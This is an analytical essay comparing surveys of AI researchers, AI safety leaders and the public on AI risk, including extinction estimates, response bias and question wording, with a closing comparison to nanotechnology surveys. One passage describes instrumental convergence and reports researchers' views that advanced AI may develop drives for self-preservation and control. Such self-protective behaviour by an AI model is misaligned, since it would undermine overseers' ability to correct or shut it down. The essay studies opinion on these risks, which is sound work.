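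Some of the gap comes from the experts' demographics. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country. Since the figure for all the experts was 56 percent, roughly three-quarters of them must have been men. If half had been women, the figure would have been about 50 percent, so the higher share of men accounts for about 6 points of the 39-point gap with the public. Differences in income and education could account for more.

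### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024, using several questions from polls of the British public so that they could compare the answers. Nine percent of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Less than 1 percent of the researchers, but 36 percent of the public, said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives.

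When picking harms from a list, however, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. The public answered in 2023 and the researchers in 2024. The researchers worked in 92 countries, with only 11 percent in the UK, but O'Donovan and colleagues found that those in the UK did not differ much from the rest on any major issue.

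They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3 percent of those invited finished it, and the responses they analysed come to 4.3 percent of the invitations.

With so few replies, non-response bias could be large, but it would have to be very strong to produce the whole gap. Suppose researchers were really as pessimistic as the public, so that of every 1,000 invited, 280 thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 720 did not. For pessimists to make up only 9 percent of those who answered, they would have to reply at about a quarter of the rate of everyone else, for example 1 percent against 4 percent. That is possible, but worried people may well be keener to answer a survey about AI. So the gap probably runs in the direction O'Donovan and colleagues found, though its true size could be quite different.

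The most quoted result from O'Donovan and colleagues comes from an open question asking researchers what one thing worries them most. In response, 3.4 percent named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. More named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). They see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy.

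The 3.4 percent depends partly on how they sorted the replies. They had separate categories for worries about aligning AI with human values or keeping control of it (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and the loss of human agency (1.0 percent). Adding all five gives 12 percent, which is still a small minority, and the true total may be lower because one reply could count in up to three categories.

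A more serious difficulty is that the question is about priority. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread lies, and who also thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it will kill everyone, may reasonably name lies as the greater worry because they are already here. Someone who thinks there is no chance of extinction could give the same answer. Telling them apart requires asking for a probability, as AI Impacts did. O'Donovan and colleagues object to that approach because it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future. The objection is reasonable, but people's answers about their main worry still aren't evidence that they think the chance of extinction is small.

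More of the researchers named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry (5.4 percent) than named existential risk. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, gives as a main finding that researchers tend to hold a deficit model of the public. Brooks's view of outsiders thus seems common in his field. But this view does not always imply that people should calm down, since someone who doesn't understand a technology's risks may worry too little.

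### Seeing high risks and high benefits

A question that asks people to weigh risks against benefits may combine two separate opinions into one answer. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard avoided this in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025). They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8 percent, and used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers about risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 40.9 percent of the scientists were ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 percent of the public.

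The scientists were also more likely to be positive about AI (20.6 percent against 4.4) and less likely to be sceptical (9.5 against 25.3). If the sceptical are people who see high risks and few benefits, as the name suggests, adding them to the ambivalent gives the share of each group who see high risks, about 50 percent of the scientists and 47 percent of the public. On that reading, the scientists were about as likely as the public to see high risks, but they expected much greater benefits.

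This is a problem for both the claim and the reply, because both try to explain why practitioners see less danger. Having a stake in AI could still explain the scientists' higher hopes, and so could knowledge, if researchers have a better idea of what AI can do for medicine or science. But explaining why people expect benefits doesn't explain why they dismiss a risk.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found the usual gap in a much smaller and less systematic sample. They recruited people in 2025 through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people fill in one another's surveys. After removing practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5, they had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Of the public, 83 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with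 46 percent of the practitioners. When asked about the future, 77 percent of the public and 51 percent of the practitioners expected a negative effect.

The sample of 76 was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Nearly half of these practitioners thought AI was bad for society, but only 9 percent of the researchers in the University College London survey thought its risks outweighed its benefits. This 37-point gap between two samples of people who work on AI is almost twice the 19-point gap between researchers and the public in the London survey. The two surveys differed in wording, year and recruitment method, and the practitioner survey is mainly useful as a warning that any of these could matter as much as whether a person works in the field.

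### Whether better-informed people worry less

All of these surveys infer knowledge from a person's job or publications. A more direct way to find out whether people who know more worry less is to test members of the public on what they know and then ask how worried they are. The marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) came close to this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, though they mainly studied who is most willing to use AI, rather than who fears it.

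They measured AI literacy, meaning what people know about AI rather than what they think they know, with two multiple-choice tests. For the first, they wrote 47 questions about where AI is used, how it works, good practice and regulation, then cut them to 25 with advice from data scientists and programmers. For the second, they took 17 competencies from earlier research on AI education and had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT write a question on each. Six studies each used one of these tests. A seventh compared 27 countries, using figures on AI skills and jobs instead of a test.

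People who scored lower were generally more receptive to AI. Among 234 undergraduates, for example, lower scorers were more willing to let a chatbot help write their assignments. Tully and colleagues traced this to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a program writes a poem are more awed that it can, which makes them want to use it. For tasks that didn't seem to need any distinctly human quality, higher scorers were more receptive.

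In one experiment, Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 people how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or cost them their humanity or their ability to connect with one another. Those who scored lower on AI literacy were more receptive to AI and also more afraid of it. People can be both because receptivity is about using a product, while fear is about what the technology may do to everyone. A person can ask a chatbot for recipes every day and still believe that its successors will be a disaster.

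In this study, people who knew more about AI feared it slightly less, as Brooks would predict. Each extra correct answer out of 17 went with a drop of about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale of fear. The reported statistics imply a correlation of about −0.11, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one, so differences in AI literacy account for about 1 percent of the variation in fear. Even this small association may reflect general knowledge rather than knowledge of AI. In another of the studies, people who did well on the AI test also tended to do well on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature, and the analysis of fear did not control for general knowledge.

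Formal education seems to make no difference to how risky people find AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. The share who saw a high risk to society was 48.3 percent among people with no more than a high-school education, 49.2 percent among those with some college and 48.1 percent among those with a four-year degree. The share who saw large benefits rose with education, from 20.8 to 27.8 percent. If a degree is any guide to knowledge of AI, the better-informed group again expected more good from AI and just as much harm. But a degree is a crude measure, because a graduate in French may know less about AI than a self-taught programmer.

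Having taken a course in AI is a better measure of knowledge. In April 2024, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues asked Harvard undergraduates whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, 2024). About 40 percent of the 273 students whose answers they kept agreed, and the 98 who had taken a computer-science class on AI were more likely to agree than the 175 who had not. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in 200 surveys. This is the opposite of what Brooks would predict, but some students may have taken the class because they were already worried, and a student club for AI safety was one of the groups behind the survey.

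Pollsters often ask whether people use AI, but use may not show knowledge. When Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often they had used various AI tools in the past six months, the heavier users scored lower on the literacy test. People who use AI can also think badly of it. More than half of the public in Loakman and Lin's survey used chatbots in their free time and 83 percent thought AI was harming society, so at least a third must have done both. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, adults aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to see high risks, at 57.4 percent, and those over 65 were the least likely, at 44.1 percent. If young adults use AI more than older adults do, familiarity has not calmed them. If a poll found that users were calmer than non-users, the reason could be that worried people avoid the tools.

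### Genetically modified food

The strongest support for the deficit model comes from genetically modified (GM) food, where scientists largely agree that the products on sale are safe to eat. In 2019 the psychologist Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that the most extreme opponents tended to know the least about science and genetics. *Framing the futures of animal-free dairy*, which summarises the research, notes that strong opponents also rated their own understanding of GM technology more highly. These findings closely match Brooks's picture of the alarmed outsider.

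Later work supports parts of this. *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle* found that about 21 percent of the people most confident in their knowledge were extremely negative about the technology, compared with 10 to 14 percent of less confident people. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, a survey of UK adults, found that people with strongly positive views of genetics and people with strongly negative ones were equally confident that they understood it well, but only the most positive did.

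People who know more about a subject do not always agree more with scientists. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that people who knew more about GM food were more likely to accept that it is safe, but people who knew more about global warming were less likely to accept that humans are causing it. The cause of the second result is unclear, but it shows that a finding about one technology may not hold for another.

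The GM result may not carry over to AI. Researchers could treat extreme opposition to GM food as a mistake because it contradicted a broad scientific consensus, but there is no such consensus about whether advanced AI will be safe. The nearest equivalent for AI is the test of fear by Tully and colleagues, which points the same way as Fernbach's result but is very weak. Tully and colleagues also did not ask people how well they thought they understood AI, so the test can't show whether the most fearful were the most overconfident.

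### American opinion in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38 percent are very concerned. The gap between these figures and the 3 percent of researchers who named existential risk means little, because Quinnipiac asked people whether this danger concerned them, while the London team asked researchers to name a single worry of their own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. The researchers, too, named malicious use more often than machines out of control.

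Recent changes in opinion are hard to attribute to ignorance. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Liberals did not forget what they knew about AI in those three years, but they may have learned more about it from the news or come to associate it with politicians and businessmen they dislike. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found Democrats and Republicans almost equally likely to see high risks to society, at 48.7 and 47.0 percent. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differ, so the true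 change may be smaller than these figures suggest.

People's worry about AI may depend more on trust than on knowledge. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a study of US adults between 2023 and 2025, found that they viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This fits the sociologists' point that people's fears are often about who is in charge.

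The public also expects less of AI than some of the people who build it. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91 percent of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

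Outsiders in these surveys expected future machines to be much less competent than insiders did, contrary to Brooks's theory that outsiders worry because they overestimate machines' competence. Tully and colleagues found something similar within the public. People with lower literacy scores thought AI less capable of tasks such as driving a car or composing a song, but feared it more. They also saw AI as magical, which fits Brooks's picture of people who don't understand what they are looking at. But if overrating machines were the main source of fear, the people who rated them highest should have been the most afraid.

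The staff of one leading AI company are not typical of people who work on AI. People who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join Anthropic, and its employees stand to gain if investors share that expectation. Both factors could explain the staff's confidence. Sacher and colleagues also did not set out to measure fear of catastrophe. They found that in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff seem to reason about jobs much as other people do, but from a different forecast of what AI will be able to do. The public's forecast is mixed. In October 2026 an index of US opinion stood at 42 out of 100, on the negative side, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that people expected AI to help the economy grow without adding jobs.

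### What a gap between two groups can show

A gap that appears in several surveys with different samples and wording is good evidence that the groups differ. The pattern across questions can also count against some explanations. If the experts were simply calmer people, or had all convinced themselves that AI is safe, they would probably worry less about every harm, but they worried as much as the public about bias and slightly more about false information. The groups also differ in knowledge, pay, sex, education and prospects, and the size of the gap cannot show how much each of these contributes or which group is right about the danger.

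By a rough calculation, ordinary knowledge of AI, of the kind measured by the literacy test that Tully and colleagues used, might explain about a fifth of the gap in concern between the public and the experts. In their test of fear, a perfect score on the literacy test was about 2 standard deviations above the average, a standard deviation being the typical distance of a score from the average. With a correlation of −0.11, a person with that score should be about 0.2 standard deviations less fearful than the average participant. In the Pew surveys, 51 percent of the public and 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited, which is a gap of about 1 standard deviation if concern follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The estimate of a fifth generously assumes that the whole correlation is due to knowledge.

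This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Fear of what AI may do to humanity differs from being more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. General education may explain some of the correlation, which would make the true share smaller. But a 17-question quiz measures knowledge imprecisely, which tends to make correlations look weaker than they are. Researchers also know a great deal that no quiz for the public covers, including what Brooks had in mind, the experience of trying to get a system to work. If that experience reassures people, researchers who have more of it should be less worried than those who have less.

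## Surveys of differences among AI researchers

Comparing AI researchers with one another is a fairer test of whether experience reassures people than comparing them with the public, because they all know at least roughly how to build an AI system. The comparison also tests the reply about self-interest, because if having a stake in AI reassures people, researchers at companies should be less worried than those at universities.

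The best data come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In October 2023 her team emailed everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people replied, or 15 percent of those with working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues appeared under the same title in October 2025.

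The survey's most quoted result is the probability respondents gave to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 percent, and the mean was 16 percent because a minority gave very high figures.

### Experience, employer and thought

Grace and colleagues found no sign that experience pushes people's forecasts further into the future, as it should if Brooks is right. Neither years in the field nor citation count significantly affected when respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The year respondents began a PhD, which the team looked up in public records, also seemed to have little to do with how well or badly they expected things to turn out.

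This is evidence against Brooks, but only for a narrow range of researchers. Everyone in the sample had recently published at a top venue, and the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. Brooks was thinking of people who have tried to turn a machine into a product, and a citation count doesn't measure that experience.

Many of these researchers share Brooks's opinion of outsiders. Fifty-five percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The 5 percent median came from the same sample. A researcher can believe that most worried people are confused and still believe that the danger is real.

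| Group in the 2023 survey | Median extinction estimate |
|---|---|
| Works in industry | 5% |
| Works in academia | 5% |
| First degree from Asia | 10% |
| First degree from North America or Europe | 5% |
| Had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question | 9% |
| Had thought "a little" or "very little" about it | 5% |

The equal medians for industry and academia are evidence against a large effect of employer. A small effect could still exist, because people answer this kind of question in round numbers. For example, if 40 percent of academics and 49 percent of company researchers gave less than 5 percent, and a quarter of each group gave exactly 5 percent, both medians would be 5 percent even though company researchers were noticeably less worried.

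The team also asked respondents to assume that machines able to do every task will exist, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Respondents in industry and academia again both gave a median of 5 percent to the worst outcome, but those in industry gave 12.75 percent to the best outcome and those in academia gave 10 percent. Bao, Calice and Brossard found the same pattern when they compared AI scientists with the public. The people closer to the technology had similar fears but higher hopes.

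The difference by amount of thought counts against Brooks's view. People who had thought a lot about the subject, enough to have their own views on it, gave nearly twice the estimate of people who could recall it coming up in a few conversations at most. Grace and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of this kind, since people may think about a danger because it already concerns them. The link between thought and worry also did not appear on a similar question with five outcomes. There, people who had thought more and people who had thought less gave the worst outcome the same median, 5 percent, and those who had thought more gave the best outcome a higher probability, 15 percent against 10. Still, it seems safe to say that thinking about the subject has not generally made AI researchers less worried.

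AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median of 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes in both 2016 and 2022, although the field changed enormously between those years. AI Impacts has since published another survey wave, from 2024, which it summarises in the title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. That summary gives no extinction estimate or comparison by employer.

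Opinions about what to do may have changed more. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The question was about the most advanced systems, not AI in general, so the rise in support for slowing down may be smaller than it looks.

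### Why an employer is a poor guide to a stake

Other surveys do find differences by employer. In the Pew survey, 60 percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of the experts at companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI.

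The reply about self-interest predicts both results. But Pew asked company staff to judge their own colleagues, and they may rate them more highly out of loyalty, because they have seen how carefully they work, or because people who distrusted companies took university jobs instead. These are the stake, knowledge and selection explanations again, and comparing respondents by employer does not show which is right. An engineer may also fully trust her own firm without thinking the technology is safe, because she fears what a careless rival or a government will do with the same methods.

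Employer is also a crude measure of a researcher's stake in AI. An academic may consult for an AI company, depend on one for grants or computing time, or hope to work at one next year. Even an academic with no such ties has a reputation that depends on the field's. "Industry" includes both people who detect fraud for a bank, whose pay would hardly change if the public turned against advanced AI, and people at the leading AI companies who own very valuable shares.

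Some AI company employees work on safety. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies the inner workings of AI models, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A survey that sorts people by employer would group him with colleagues who make the models more capable.

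Comparing researchers by employer understates the effect of a large financial stake in AI, because some academics have one and some company researchers don't. Suppose that such a stake halves a person's extinction estimate from 8 to 4 percent, and that 20 percent of academics and 50 percent of company researchers have one. The average estimate would be 7.2 percent at universities and 6.0 percent at companies, a difference of 1.2 points when the stake's true effect is 4. Because people tend to give round numbers, a researcher could easily find no difference at all. The equal medians in the AI Impacts survey therefore make it unlikely that working for a company greatly changes people's estimates of extinction risk, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of owning many shares in one.

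### The dispute over the 5 percent

The AI Impacts figure has attracted more criticism than any other number in this debate, mainly about who answers the survey, how it asks the questions and who funds it.

One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Grace's post announcing the results, doubted the value of a survey with a 15 percent response rate. The commenter argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently.

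AI Impacts replied in October 2025 that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, which would be surprising if the extinction questions were driving sceptics away. The median was also 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of very advanced AI, who are unlikely to have taken part out of worry.

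In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent, but this share would be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply. If the true share among all AI researchers were 50 percent, the more worried half would only need to have replied at a rate of 17.3 percent, against 12.7 percent for the rest. Such a modest difference could easily exist, so the true median may well be a little under 5 percent. It would take a much larger bias to account for most of the worry. Of the respondents, 38 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10 percent. For the true share to be only 10 percent, researchers with this view would have to have replied about five and a half times as often as everyone else.

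AI Impacts estimates that about 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have given a figure below 5 percent, the share giving 5 percent or more would fall from 58 to 49 percent. This calculation limits how much their leaving could have biased the result, but it doesn't account for people who ignored the email.

At least one prominent researcher, the former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, read the questions and declined to take part, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. AI Impacts' defence doesn't address cases like his. Looking only at respondents who have hardly thought about the subject excludes enthusiasts for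 AI safety, but it doesn't account for sceptics who have thought about it a good deal and refuse to answer.

Response rates also matter for the comparison between industry and academia. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not, and found that those working in industry were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the people contacted overall. This hardly affects the overall median, since the industry and academic medians were the same. But if the industry researchers who did not respond were mostly those who think the whole subject is nonsense, or who felt uneasy discussing it, the industry median is too high and its match with the academic median is partly an accident.

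The critics have a better case about the wording of the questions than they seem to have noticed. The team randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing extinction or similar | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
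| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

If people fail to control an advanced AI and it wipes them out, an AI advance has caused their extinction. So the outcome in the middle row cannot be more probable than the one above it, yet respondents gave it a higher probability. Chance would produce a difference in means this large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a particular way for the disaster to happen probably made it easier to imagine, and so made it seem more likely to respondents. Wording matters in other surveys too. When Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar but not identical question, the median was 2 percent, according to AI Impacts.

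A more extreme result comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting study. Its organisers found that college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents are so confused, and points out that someone who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that 5 percent is a typing mistake, but it doesn't show that 5 percent is a considered judgement. The result for loss of control suggests that for many people it is a rough estimate, which a different wording of the question could have doubled or halved.

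The survey was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for a great deal of AI safety research. Critics of the industry suspect practitioners of bias because of who pays them, and the same reasoning applies to this survey. AI Impacts answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, so nobody needed to please a funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on making the sample more representative and then distort it.

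Nobody has shown deliberate distortion, and it would be risky because the data are published. But funding can have an effect without it. A foundation worried about extinction pays for a survey that asks about extinction, as one worried about wages would pay for a survey about wages. The funder's interest then affects which figure becomes well known more than how large that figure is. Much the same could be true of a company that funds research on what AI can do for medicine.

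AI Impacts, in turn, criticizes the University College London survey. It objects that the response rate was about 4 percent, that O'Donovan and colleagues chose whom to invite by a method that others cannot check, and that they excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. These are real weaknesses, and the AI Impacts survey had a higher response rate, but its questions are not necessarily better. A 15 percent response to a question that people find hard to answer consistently may tell us less about their opinions than a 4 percent response to one they find easy.

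### How 5 percent and 3 percent can both be right

The median of 5 percent is a probability, so it doesn't contradict the London survey, in which only about 3 percent of researchers chose existential risk as their greatest worry. The AI Impacts data also suggest why so few people would choose extinction.

In that survey, one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 25 percent or more. If researchers named extinction as their greatest worry only when they thought it about as likely as not, fewer than 10 percent could name it, and a figure of 3 or 4 percent would not be surprising. The others would choose something they considered more certain. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues might well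 have got a similar result to the London team's if they had asked the same question.

The contrast is still informative. A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people means an expected 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from deepfakes. Someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first even at half a percent. Either most researchers, like most people, don't rank their worries this way, or they are much less sure of the 5 percent than of their opinions about false information and jobs.

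A third possibility is that respondents were not thinking of deaths. The question also covers permanent and severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that respondents may have assigned little of the probability to literal extinction, since some wrote in other outcomes. This matters more for headlines about extinction than for whether practitioners are calm, because a person who sees a 5 percent chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future is not calm in any ordinary sense.

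### Field's survey of what researchers know

The AI Impacts team asked how much people had thought about advanced AI but did not test what they knew about it. Field came closer in his 2025 survey of 111 experts, which had them rate their familiarity with eight terms from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four terms came from ordinary machine learning, ranging from "machine learning algorithms" to Markov random fields, which model how each variable in a set depends on its neighbours. The other four came from AI safety and included instrumental convergence (the idea that machines with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves) and scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors).

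Field also asked how far people agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers formed two clusters, which he calls the views of AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. In the first, people who believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to believe that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the second, people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

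The clusters are sets of opinions that go together, and they don't divide the researchers into two camps. The average answer to the statement about tools was almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Also, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

People who were more familiar with the safety terms were more likely to hold the agent view. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field's conclusion, which applies the deficit model to experts, is that scepticism about AI safety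 may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.05 and −0.40. The survey also has problems that make even this estimate uncertain.

Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded. He drew most of his list from authors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, but found most of his safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also funded his study. The percentages he gives for each occupation fit a total of 86 people (57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others), so presumably some of the 111 respondents never stated their job. The industry group agreed slightly more than academics that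 catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.6 against 3.3 on a five-point scale, but with only 14 people in the group, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The industry group was also the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time.

The eight safety researchers could have produced the whole correlation. They averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, far below everyone else. Because they meet the term "instrumental convergence" at work, they were plausibly also about 2 standard deviations more familiar with it than the other respondents. These two differences alone would give the full sample a correlation of about −0.24, even if knowing the term made no difference among the other respondents. To rule this out, Field would need to report the correlation without the safety researchers.

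The abstract also wrongly states that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes practitioners look more ignorant than they were. In fact, 21 percent knew the concept fairly well or better, and at least 37 percent knew something about it. People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the sample knew at most the name, yet 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, so at least some of them must have reached that conclusion without knowing what the term meant.

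One finding supports Brooks. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine learning than the other experts, especially about difficult topics such as Markov random fields. So even within the field, the people who worry most may know less about building AI than their colleagues. But the difference was small and based on about eight people.

Familiarity with the terms may also reflect schooling more than skill. Twenty-six percent of the academics were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the textbook principle of choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data. The figure for all the experts was 43 percent, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the non-academics did not know the phrase, though many of them build AI systems for a living. A better test would have people find the fault in a training run, or predict which of two models will perform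 better, and then compare their scores with their extinction estimates.

### The estimates of safety leaders

People who lead work on AI safety should know the most about AI's risks. In a February 2026 survey of 59 of them, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 25 percent, five times the median among published AI researchers. The safety leaders' estimate seems the one to trust if expertise in the danger is what counts.

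People become safety leaders partly because they are worried. One in ten researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 25 percent or more. If that share holds for everyone the team contacted, that is about 1,800 people, enough to fill the 59 posts thirty times. An organisation that recruited only from this group would have a median estimate of at least 25 percent before anyone had learned anything on the job. Similarly, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, unlike most other philosophers, but few atheists treat this difference as a reason to convert.

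Safety leaders also have a stake in AI being seen as dangerous. None of this shows that they are wrong, and some of them surely changed their minds because of what they read, as Bengio did. But a survey of people who now hold these posts misses those who examined the same arguments, found them weak and went back to ordinary research. If 100 people spent a year studying the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and only the 30 it convinced stayed, a later survey of the staff would find everyone convinced, even though the argument had failed to convince the other 70.

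For that reason, the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the question are a better guide to how studying it affects opinion. They include people who were not persuaded as well as people who were. Their median was 9 percent, much closer to the 5 percent of colleagues who had given it little thought than to the 25 percent of the safety leaders.

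## Surveys of nanotechnology experts and the public

Many AI safety leaders took up their work because they were already worried, so it is hard to tell how their knowledge has affected their opinions. Nanotechnology's risk specialists come from an older profession. Johansson and Boholm explain that the toxicologists who test nanomaterials belong to a field that grew out of research on asbestos and miners' lungs, and whose researchers studied very small particles for decades before anyone called them nanoparticles. These toxicologists are less likely to have chosen their careers out of fear of nanotechnology. Surveys can therefore compare scientists who build the materials with scientists who study their possible harms, and compare both with the public.

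### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, asked 375 lay people and 46 experts in Switzerland to rate the risks of 20 uses of nanotechnology, each described in a short scenario. The lay people saw greater risks than the experts did, though both groups thought asbestos, included for comparison, was much more dangerous than nanotechnology. Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues (2007), in *Risks and nanotechnology*, reported that the public was more concerned than either experts or industry.

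In November of the same year, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, reported nearly the opposite. They telephoned 1,015 US adults and mailed identically worded questions to American scientists with often-cited recent papers on nanotechnology, 363 of whom replied. The table shows the share of each group who thought nanotechnology might lead to each harm. The pollution figures come from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, and the rest from Mody (2008), *The larger world of nano*.

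| Possible harm | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | 30% | 20% |
| More pollution | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of privacy | 30% | 44% |
| An arms race | 15% | 33% |
| Loss of US jobs | 6% | 38% |

The public also worried more than the scientists about terrorists using the technology and about self-replicating robots.

Separating the types of risk resolves part of the conflict. Siegrist and colleagues compared the groups across many uses at once, which can hide a particular harm that worries experts more than the public. In *Opinion on Nanotechnology*, Besley, Kramer and Priest asked experts to rate a range of risks. The experts treated risks to health and the environment as one kind, and risks involving privacy, weapons and the economy as another. They considered the health and environmental risks the greatest.

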